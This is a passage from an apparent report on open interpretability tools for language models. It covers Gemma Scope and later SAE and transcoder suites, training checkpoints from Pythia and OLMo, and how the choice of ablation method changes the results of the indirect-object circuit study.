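The suite covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models (the names give the approximate number of parameters in billions) and three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models, each layer has SAEs at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. Each site has SAEs of two widths (numbers of latents). The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B has 42, which makes $(26 + 42) \times 3 \times 2 = 408$ combinations of layer, site and width. This fits Google's description of "more than 400" SAEs. Most combinations come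 in several levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000.

Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. It also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The storage for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B shows where that number comes from. The model's residual stream has 3,584 entries, most of the SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens or more, and each number takes four bytes:

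$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB}$$

This figure is calculated from the published dimensions, and the paper rounds it to 100 TiB. Google kept the activations to train many SAEs on them. According to Lieberum and colleagues, storing them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model once to regenerate them.

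A user needs none of this data. An SAE with 16,384 latents for the residual stream of the 2B model, which has 2,304 entries, consists almost entirely of two matrices:

$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 75.5 \text{ million numbers} \approx 302 \text{ MB}$$

This figure is also calculated at four bytes per number. The two figures are for different models, so their ratio slightly exaggerates the difference. The 2B SAE was trained on 4 billion tokens, or about 37 terabytes of activations, which is still around 120,000 times the size of the file the user downloads.

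Training one SAE is much easier than training the suite. With 131,000 latents, Google's setup processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI hardware. That works out to about a day for 8 billion tokens, provided the disks can supply more than a gigabyte of activations per second. A well-equipped university group could probably manage this for one layer. Very few groups could do it for every layer and site of a model, which is necessary for following a computation from the first layer to the last.

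### Loading an SAE and reading a latent

The usual way to load a published SAE is Decode Research's *SAELens*, a free library for training and using SAEs. It takes a few lines:

```python
import sae_lens
suite = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
which = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = sae_lens.SAE.from_pretrained(release=suite, sae_id=which)
strengths = sae.encode(acts)
rebuilt = sae.decode(strengths)
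```

Here `acts` holds the residual stream after layer 12, which the user collects with TransformerLens, NNsight or plain hooks. For a 128-token text, `acts` has 128 rows and 2,304 columns. The encoder turns it into a table of 128 rows and 16,384 columns in which nearly every entry is zero.

SAELens accepts any activations with the right number of columns, so someone who collects them from layer 11 by mistake will get strengths that look normal but mean very little. Comparing `rebuilt` with `acts` is a quick check, because a large error suggests that the activations came from the wrong place or that a library changed them. Gemma Scope's transcoders need particular care because they are meant for weights with the learned normalisation scale folded in, so Lieberum and colleagues printed the exact TransformerLens settings in their appendix.

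After encoding, the user has a list of active latents for each token, each identified only by a number. Most people look up what a number stands for on Neuronpedia, a free website with a page, or dashboard, for each latent in the suites it hosts. A dashboard typically shows texts on which the latent is strong, with the tokens shaded by strength. In an example from Google DeepMind's announcement, a latent is active on "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus", on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". A reader would probably conclude that the latent has to do with idioms, as Google DeepMind did.

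The dashboard also gives a short explanation generated by a language model. For latent 2524 in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B, the explanation from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini is "references to parameters in discussions or descriptions of systems or functions". The page lists the SAE's settings and other latents with similar directions. Visitors can search all the explanations for a word to quickly find candidate latents for a concept. None of this requires writing code or having a graphics card.

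Neuronpedia publishes test results for whole SAEs too. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* covers the SAE loaded above. It lists the model's prediction loss as 2.94 normally and 3.05 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Wiping out the activation altogether raises the loss to 12.44. The headline score compares these three numbers:

$$\frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} \approx 0.99$$

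The score looks nearly perfect because its zero point is a badly damaged model. An increase of 0.11 in the loss means the model gives the correct next token roughly 10% less probability on average. That's a good result for a list of about a hundred latents, but the SAE still loses something the model uses.

### Transcoders and the open circuit-tracing tools

SAEs show what is present at one point in a model. Researchers who study circuits also want to know how one latent leads to another, and the MLPs between them make this hard to work out. A transcoder replaces the MLP for this purpose. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to imitate its output:

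$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Its reconstruction error is $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$, and training again adds a penalty for each active latent.

Suppose latent $i$ sits in an early layer and latent $j$ in a later one. If the researcher holds the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at their values for one prompt, latent $i$'s direct contribution to latent $j$ at the same token is

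$$f_i \times (e_j \cdot d_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ reads. If $f_i$ is 4 and the product of the two directions is 0.5, the early latent adds 2 to the later one's strength before the threshold. Adding up such contributions, including those that travel through attention, gives an attribution graph. This is a diagram of which latents fed which others on the way to a particular output.

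On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library that generates these graphs for open models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research built the viewer. Users can generate a graph for their own prompt, label and share it, and change a latent's strength to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic reports that it had already used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It says the graphs show only part of how the model reaches its output.

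Anthropic's Gemma graphs rely on transcoders from Gemma Scope. Google had trained just one suite, for the 2B model, and described it in an appendix. At the same sparsity, the transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did, which contradicted earlier work on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues listed several possible reasons, including a coding mistake. Ten months later, these transcoders were part of the best-known open tool for tracing circuits. Availability seems to have steered research here, though circuit tracing needs transcoders whatever their loss, and there were few others to choose from.

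More have since appeared. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders that Hanna and colleagues had published for the Qwen 3 models, with 163,840 latents each. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used four published suites for models from three companies, though it also required some new transcoders. Three of the four suites have open licences. The fourth, a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, was easy to download, but using it required the author's permission.

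### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind announced the second suite, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. The technical paper is dated 16 September, which may be why some people place the release in the autumn. The suite covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To build it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained over a trillion parameters.

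McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the contents, which fall into these groups:

| Released object | Layers | Gemma 3 sizes |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on attention output, MLP output and residual stream | every layer | all five |
| Transcoders, with and without a skip connection | every layer | all five |
| SAEs and transcoders in a wider choice of widths and sparsities | four layers | all five |
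| Crosscoders | four layers together | all five |
| Cross-layer transcoders | all layers together | 270M and 1B |

A skip connection adds a direct route from the transcoder's input to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Part of what an MLP does is linear. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can compute that part, so the latents only need to represent the rest. In Google's tests, the skip connection improved reconstruction at a given sparsity.

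The last two rows deal with concepts that a model spreads over several layers, so that an SAE on any one layer captures only part of them. A crosscoder learns one set of latents for four layers at once. Each latent reads from one layer and helps to rebuild that layer and the later ones. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the outputs of the MLPs in all layers. It makes attribution graphs smaller, since one latent can replace a chain of near-copies, but the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and needs $26 \times 27 / 2 = 351$ decoders, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953. This probably explains why Google made cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

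The biggest change for safety research is that every SAE and transcoder now has a version for the chat-tuned model. The first suite included chat versions only for three layers of the 9B model. Behaviours such as refusing a request, or complying with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal), occur mainly in chat models. McDougall and colleagues took prompts from two public collections of conversations, generated responses with the chat models and continued training the existing SAEs on the resulting activations. This takes much less compute than training new SAEs from scratch.

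In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but hopes the release will still be useful to others.

### Other suites and signs of use

Other companies have followed. Qwen (2026), the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, announced an open suite on 30 April 2026. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Qwen-Scope*, describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Google presented its suites mainly as research tools, whereas the Qwen team aims its suite at developers. AI Beat's *Qwen-Scope* lists four uses the team demonstrates: steering a model's output without retraining it, finding duplicate test questions, detecting toxic text, and discouraging unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning. Neuronpedia hosts dashboards for this suite too, but according to its *Qwen Scope*, visitors can't yet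 search for latents by running their own text through the model.

Almost no figures exist for how many people use these suites. The HuggingFace landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* is marked as not tracking downloads, and Anthropic announced its tools too early to report any usage numbers. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository, which holds the residual-stream SAEs for the 2B model, had 11 likes about nine months after Google uploaded the files. The number of users is clearly far higher, since few people click the like button on a repository of weights.

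Researchers and teachers use the suites. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling work on why models hallucinate, on finding secrets hidden in a model and on training safer models, and links to a paper on each. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows that people other than the publishers reuse transcoders across several model families. ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, has used the first Gemma Scope in its teaching material and plans to switch to the second.

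### Choosing a layer, width and sparsity

A user who wants an SAE for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has many to choose from. For layer 16 at a width of 65,536, Google's repository has five, which average 21, 38, 69, 128 and 244 active latents per token. If the other layers and the smaller width have about as many, there are around 260 SAEs for the residual stream of this small model.

For the first suite, Google made the choice easier by labelling one SAE per layer and width "canonical", the one that averages close to 100 active latents. Nobody has shown that 100 is the right number; it is a convention. The label didn't extend to the transcoders. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes picking a transcoder file by hand for each layer, partly because the version of SAELens used couldn't load transcoders. The files chosen for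 the first nine layers range from 70 to 115 active latents.

Google DeepMind recommends that people looking for latents linked to a behaviour use Gemma Scope 2 with 262,000 latents and "medium" sparsity, which means 30 to 60 are active at a time. That number of active latents is around half the old convention, so a study that moves from one suite to the other changes how fine-grained its units are as well as the model. For attribution graphs, Google DeepMind suggests considering only 16,000 latents, since wider transcoders can require a very large amount of computation.

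As an SAE gets wider, one general latent often splits into several specific ones, and it's unclear whether this helps on practical tasks. But narrow SAEs miss some concepts altogether, so failing to find a concept in a 16,000-latent SAE is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. It makes sense to repeat the search at other widths and layers. This is easier with released SAEs because users don't have to train their own, but they still have to decide when to stop searching.

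The instructions also need checking. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on HuggingFace for the 4B chat model includes an example that tries to load layer 12. The technical paper lists layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for that folder, so the example will probably fail as printed. The user will see an error message immediately, so this is a much less serious problem than an example that loads the wrong layer without an error.

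### Judging an automatic explanation

A suite with millions of latents needs automatic explanations because no team could read that many dashboards. These explanations rest on a limited sample. The narrower Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, but the dashboard for latent 2524 draws on 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A sample of that size would contain about three examples of a latent that fires once in a million tokens.

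The explanation of latent 2524 is easy to doubt. It mentions "discussions or descriptions of systems or functions", but the latent is in the model's first layer, where the network has done very little with the context. The latent might just respond to the word "parameter". A user can test this in a few minutes by encoding some sentences that use the word in another sense and others that describe a system's settings without using it.

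McDougall and colleagues score explanations of latents automatically. They show a language model some texts on which a latent fires and some on which it doesn't, and ask for an explanation. They then give the model the explanation and a shuffled list of texts, and ask it to pick those on which the latent fires. Explanations tend to score slightly better for latents that fire less often.

An explanation can do well on this kind of score by separating the two groups of texts, even if it is inaccurate. Suppose a latent fires only on dogs and the explanation is "animals". The explanation will get full marks if none of the other texts mentions an animal. A harder test would include texts about cats. The score also measures only when the latent fires, not what it does to the model's output. To find that out, the user has to change the latent's strength and watch the output, as in activation patching.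 Neuronpedia and Anthropic's library both have tools for this, but the user still has to decide which result would count against the explanation.

### When no release covers the model

Researchers whose model has no published SAEs still face the highest costs, though they can sometimes use SAEs trained on a closely related model. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version, and these harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on it directly. The base SAEs compared less favourably on how closely their reconstructions matched the activations. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, base SAEs could miss the very features that someone studying chat behaviour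 wants to find.

Ready-trained SAEs can also perform badly on some kinds of text. The Gemma Scope SAEs did worst on Europarl, a collection of multilingual parliamentary texts, probably because their training data was mostly English.

If nothing trained on a related model will work, users have to train their own. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) needed transcoders for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained one with 131,072 latents for each MLP they studied, making four passes over a dataset of 10 billion tokens. Each transcoder has about 1.07 billion weights. A set for all 32 layers would therefore have about 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model under study.

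It can be hard to know whether such work is necessary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, from the same month, also reports that no public transcoders seemed to exist for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses a published set for the base version of that model, which it credits to a 2024 paper. Either the files appeared later than the paper or people overlooked them. Nobody keeps a complete catalogue, so people who want to adopt these methods must also spend time finding out what exists.

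Ready-trained sparse autoencoders rarely exist for specialised models. *Chessformer* (2026) presents MAIA-3, a transformer that plays chess, so suites trained on English text are useless for it. The researchers trained their own cross-layer transcoder on a month of online blitz games. It covers two layers, partly because they lacked the computing power for more and partly because early trials suggested that these two were the easiest to interpret. They trained it on an earlier checkpoint of MAIA-3, so its latents describe a slightly different network from the final one.

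Google offers a tutorial with code for training a JumpReLU SAE, which reduces the effort of learning and coding but not the computing required. Training on less text from a narrower domain can reduce that too. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a home-made suite for a newer Qwen model, with an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, while even the least-trained SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on about 36 times as many tokens. The smaller amount may well be enough for the suite's purpose, which is to select features for training a small helper model that speeds up the large one on coding tasks. Someone who wanted to study how the same model refuses requests would probably have to train a new set of SAEs.

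## Shared checkpoints, standard models and standard tasks

A ready-trained sparse autoencoder describes a network at one point in its training, usually the end. Researchers need checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers saved during training, to study when an ability appeared, which data produced it, and whether a second training run would have produced the same mechanism.

### What saved training steps add

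*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compares how many checkpoints the best-known families of language models offered for every model in the family. GPT-2 had one, OPT two, BLOOM eight and GPT-Neo 30. The paper's own family, also called Pythia, has 154.

Pythia is a set of 16 models from EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and each step updated the weights after a batch of about 2.1 million tokens. EleutherAI saved a checkpoint before the first step, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and at every thousandth step, for a total of 2,464 checkpoints across the 16 models.

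Within each set of eight, all the models processed the same data in the same order, and a published script rebuilds the exact batch used at any step. Biderman and colleagues ran three small studies to show what this setup allows. In the first, they found that a passage's place in the training order doesn't affect the model's chance of memorising it. In the second, they found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data, but only after step 65,000. This link was largely absent from the smaller models.

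In the third study, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns made feminine, which reduced gender bias on the benchmark they had chosen. Researchers can detect bias from a model's final weights, but a restart like this lets them test whether particular data caused it. The restart also costs a fraction of a full run because EleutherAI has already paid for the earlier steps.

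The checkpoints are free, but using them takes storage and computing. At two bytes per weight, the 154 checkpoints of one 2.8-billion-parameter model take up about 860 GB, and studying all of them means running the analysis 154 times.

### How a circuit forms during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used Pythia to follow four simple behaviours through training. In the best known, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other three test whether the model picks a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, and an end year for a war later than its start year.

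The researchers needed a circuit for each behaviour at each checkpoint. Patching every connection one by one would have been too slow, so they estimated the effects from the model's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance while everything else received corrupted input. If they covered all six model sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, they found 3,696 circuits.

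For the Mary-and-John task, the most important components are name-mover heads, attention heads that find the right name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. In models of different sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens (about steps 1,000 to 4,000, within the first 3% of training), as the model began to get the task right or just before. Only about four of Pythia's checkpoints fall in this window, and a model family with two or eight checkpoints per model could easily have had none there.

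Some attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed stable. Someone with only the final weights would not know that this head had once been important.

Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the steps of the final circuit and measured, at each checkpoint they tested, how much of the effect at each step went through the expected kind of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they didn't shift dramatically when individual heads dropped out. A description of the algorithm therefore seems to stay accurate longer than a list of important heads, which can go out of date if the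 developer continues training.

This evidence comes from easy tasks in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest models out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute, and they warn that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms. They also had only one training run for each model size, so they couldn't tell whether the timing, or the changeover between heads, was peculiar to that run.

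### More training runs and longer ones

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a later extension of Pythia, makes it possible to check this. It adds nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each copy has a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and how the software shuffles the data. The 45 new runs bring the total to ten per size and add almost 7,000 checkpoints.

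Training was mostly consistent across seeds. Linear probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech and sentiment, generally began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers with sudden spikes in the training loss. A researcher who had studied only one of those runs could not have known that it was unusual.

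Van der Wal and colleagues found that copies of a model trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual multiple-choice questions. At the end of training, agreement between copies was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A mechanism that explains one copy's answer may therefore not explain another's. Nobody seems to have repeated the circuit study on the new runs yet.

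Computing costs limited this release to small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and analysed 21 checkpoints from them, but never published the checkpoints. Training is the expensive part of such a study, and outsiders would have to pay for it again.

The main source of checkpoints from larger and more recent models is OLMo, a project of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the institute announced OLMo in May 2023 and released the first models in February 2024, OLMo 2 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025. The institute publishes training data, code and evaluations as well as checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because some checkpoints were still missing.

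Researchers download an OLMo checkpoint from HuggingFace by adding a label to the model's name. *Output Dilution* (2026) lists the checkpoints it used to study OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. They run from `step5000-tokens20B` to step 1,200,000. If the number of tokens per step is constant, the last checkpoint comes after nearly 5 trillion tokens, about 16 times the 300 billion in a Pythia run. Researchers can therefore use OLMo to check whether a mechanism that looks settled after 300 billion tokens stays that way.

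OLMo models are also more capable. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter base model comes within a few points of strong open models on mathematics and coding. Other developers now publish similar material. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model released with a checkpoint from every major stage of training, including the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. One checkpoint per stage is enough to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, but not to see when a change happened during that stage.

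### How far behind the standard subjects are

Most interpretability studies don't need a training history, but many still use the same few models, most clearly GPT-2 small. It's free, it runs on almost any computer, and each study of it produces code, test sentences and results that make the next one easier. Tigges and colleagues say they chose their four tasks partly because earlier work on other models had given them clues about what the mechanisms might look like. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small but warns that the model may use different mechanisms from larger ones.

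The survey in *NNsight and NDIF* gives the best available measure of this habit. The NNsight developers started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of research on the inner workings of language models. They removed surveys, tutorials, library reports and anything without experiments. They also removed work from before 2019 and papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing gets about 25%.

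Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures probably get the direction right, but they have some weaknesses. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the developers estimated one from models of similar size. The size ratio compares research with what companies release, so it would have grown even if every researcher had kept the same subject. The sample also leaves out closed models, so it misses what companies learn about their own largest systems.

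The developers suggest that the gap exists partly because more capable models weren't available earlier, and partly because of engineering and infrastructure. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory, which requires many cards across several machines and a lot of code to coordinate them. The explanation may still be right, but it needs testing against others because the developers' own product removes this kind of work.

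By their account, labs with high-end graphics cards can already study models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the big jump in difficulty comes after that. This jump can explain why few people studied the very largest open models, but it explains much less about why so many chose small ones. A researcher could run an 8-billion-parameter model on a single good card, because the model takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight.

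Limited computing explains more of the choice, at least in the studies described above. Tigges and colleagues skipped the two largest Pythia models, and in the larger models they did study, they tested the algorithm on only about a third of the available checkpoints. They used 70 sentences for the Mary-and-John task, partly because that many fitted into memory. van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters to leave enough computing for more seeds and checkpoints. Stella Biderman, a lead author of the Pythia paper, was on both teams, so they presumably knew how to run the bigger models. Hosting a model for them would have solved only part of the problem, because someone would still have had to supply the computing for each extra experiment.

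Small models can also be the right choice scientifically. If an algorithm is similar at 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, as Tigges and colleagues found for their naming task, it makes sense to study the small version in more detail. But this only works for things that small models do. Anyone who studied only the small models of Biderman and colleagues would have barely seen the link they found in the larger ones between how common a term is and accuracy.

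The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody asked the researchers why they picked their models. A repeat count would help, since researchers should have moved to much larger models once services like NDIF became available if hosting was the main obstacle. A shortage of computing or a preference for familiar models would have kept them on smaller ones. There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for 2025 or 2026. Several recent studies use Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the models researchers usually study have probably become more capable, but so have the best open models.

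### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the Mary-and-John task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They called it indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. Across all the sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher.

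Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They took a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along chosen routes to later parts of the model. If the logit difference fell, that route mattered. This led them to a circuit that works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that one name (John) has already appeared.
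2. Other heads pass this on, so that later heads pay less attention to the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name (Mary) to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of the model, counting each head at each token position separately. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the circuit includes 18% of them. Some of these do things a programmer would be unlikely to write by hand. For example, a few lower the model's score for the right answer, possibly to keep it from being overconfident.

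When the researchers disabled all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead. They identified eight of these backup heads. Such backups probably also explain why averaging out the three main heads in the Murano test described earlier didn't weaken the model's preference at all. A simple test of whether a component is necessary can fail because the model has a substitute.

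Wang and colleagues tested their explanation more thoroughly than most circuit studies do. When they disabled everything outside the circuit, the remaining logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a measure they called faithfulness. They also checked whether removing parts of the circuit affected the circuit and the full model equally. It did for random subsets, but a search for the worst cases found groups of heads whose removal affected the two very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit is still missing something important.

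They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, adding a sentence that repeats Mary should cause errors. With that sentence added, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

They published the code in a repository called Easy-Transformer, named after the library that later became TransformerLens. Many other projects have since used the task. Tigges and colleagues made their sentences with the original generator, and the NNsight developers took the prompts for their timing tests from the dataset. Developers of automatic circuit-finding methods have used known circuits like this one to check their programs. If a program finds the same heads and connections as the human researchers, it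 has presumably worked. It is therefore important to know how much the original circuit depends on the way it was tested.

### Three ways to disable a component

To test a circuit, a researcher has to disable, or ablate, everything outside it. A component always sends some numbers on to the rest of the model, so the researcher has to decide what to put in their place. There are three common choices:

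- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from one other prompt, which makes it a form of activation patching.

In an invented example, a head outputs two numbers. The first is 5 on every prompt and signals to later layers that a name should come next. The second depends on which name is correct and is 1 on the current prompt.

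| Ablation | Output in place of (5, 1) | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | no sign that a name should come next |
| Mean | (5, 0) | a name should come next, but not which one |
| Resample, from a prompt with the opposite answer | (5, −1) | a name should come next, and the wrong one |

Zero ablation tests everything the head does, while the other two methods test only what varies between the prompts. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never have received in training, and because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept some useful information, such as the fact that one name appears twice.

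In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much these decisions matter. They list six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate heads or the connections between them. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one receives. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

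They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Their score is the share of the full model's logit difference that survives when only the circuit is intact:

$$\frac{F(x)_{\text{right}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{right}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $F$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The original method gave 87%. Some other reasonable choices gave quite different results:

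| Change | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
| Ablate outside heads only, but ignore which token positions belong to the circuit | lower |
| Average over a larger set of prompts for mean ablation | higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the giver first | higher |
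| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the first test, which covers those connections at those positions, fits their claim best. Its median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. A perfect explanation should score 100%, so a higher score is also a sign that something is missing.

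The last row of the table changes how the score is calculated, not the model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. If the researcher adds up each pair first, the circuit scores 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. If the researcher calculates a percentage for each prompt first, the results are 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Miller and colleagues found a few percentages in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model is nearly undecided on a prompt. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts.

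The choice of ablation method affects which circuits people find, as well as how they score them. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights come from a human-written program, so the right algorithm is known. One of these transformers calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. It has a connection that carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information and breaks the model, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the model's output doesn't change.

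An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the resample-ablation circuit, the methods recovered it perfectly. The "right" circuit therefore depends on the type of ablation, even when the algorithm is fully known.

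A software library has to set a default ablation or show one in its tutorial. Using that ablation saves a newcomer time, but it also decides part of the research question. Miller and colleagues argue that zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits those who only want to know how the model chooses between two names. Their library, AutoCircuit, supports zero, mean and resample ablation for TransformerLens models. Repeating a test with all three takes little extra effort, and if a circuit passes under only one, the claim about it needs to be narrower.

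### The streetlight charge

Critics, including the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, worry that the field is doing "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers choose models and tasks on which their methods are likely to work, then treat the results as evidence that the methods work in general. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, rather than where he dropped them, because he can see there.

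The indirect-object task partly fits this description. Wang and colleagues say they chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks because even small models can do them. These are sensible reasons for a first study, but success on such tasks is weak evidence of how often circuit analysis would succeed on a behaviour chosen because it was dangerous or puzzling, such as a model deceiving its user. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose behaviours before knowing whether they were easy to explain, and publish the failures too.

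The main reply is that studying the same models and tasks makes results comparable, so later researchers can build on them or correct them. Wang and colleagues compare their work to biologists' use of model organisms, species that many labs study in great detail to learn things that apply more widely. The history of the circuit gives this argument some support. Miller and colleagues could show how much the ablation matters because they had a detailed circuit, a public dataset and a published score to start from. Tigges and colleagues could look for the same algorithm in another family of models because someone had already described it in GPT-2. If every team had picked its own model and task, differences between methods would have been much harder to tell apart from differences between models.

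This is a good defence of using the circuit to test methods, but a weaker one of using it to learn about language models in general, because a model organism is only useful for that if researchers also check other species. The Pythia results are encouraging, since most of the algorithm carried over, but some heads behave differently. In GPT-2 small they push against the right answer, while closely related heads in Pythia help by suppressing the wrong name. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name.

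## What happened when other research tools became cheap

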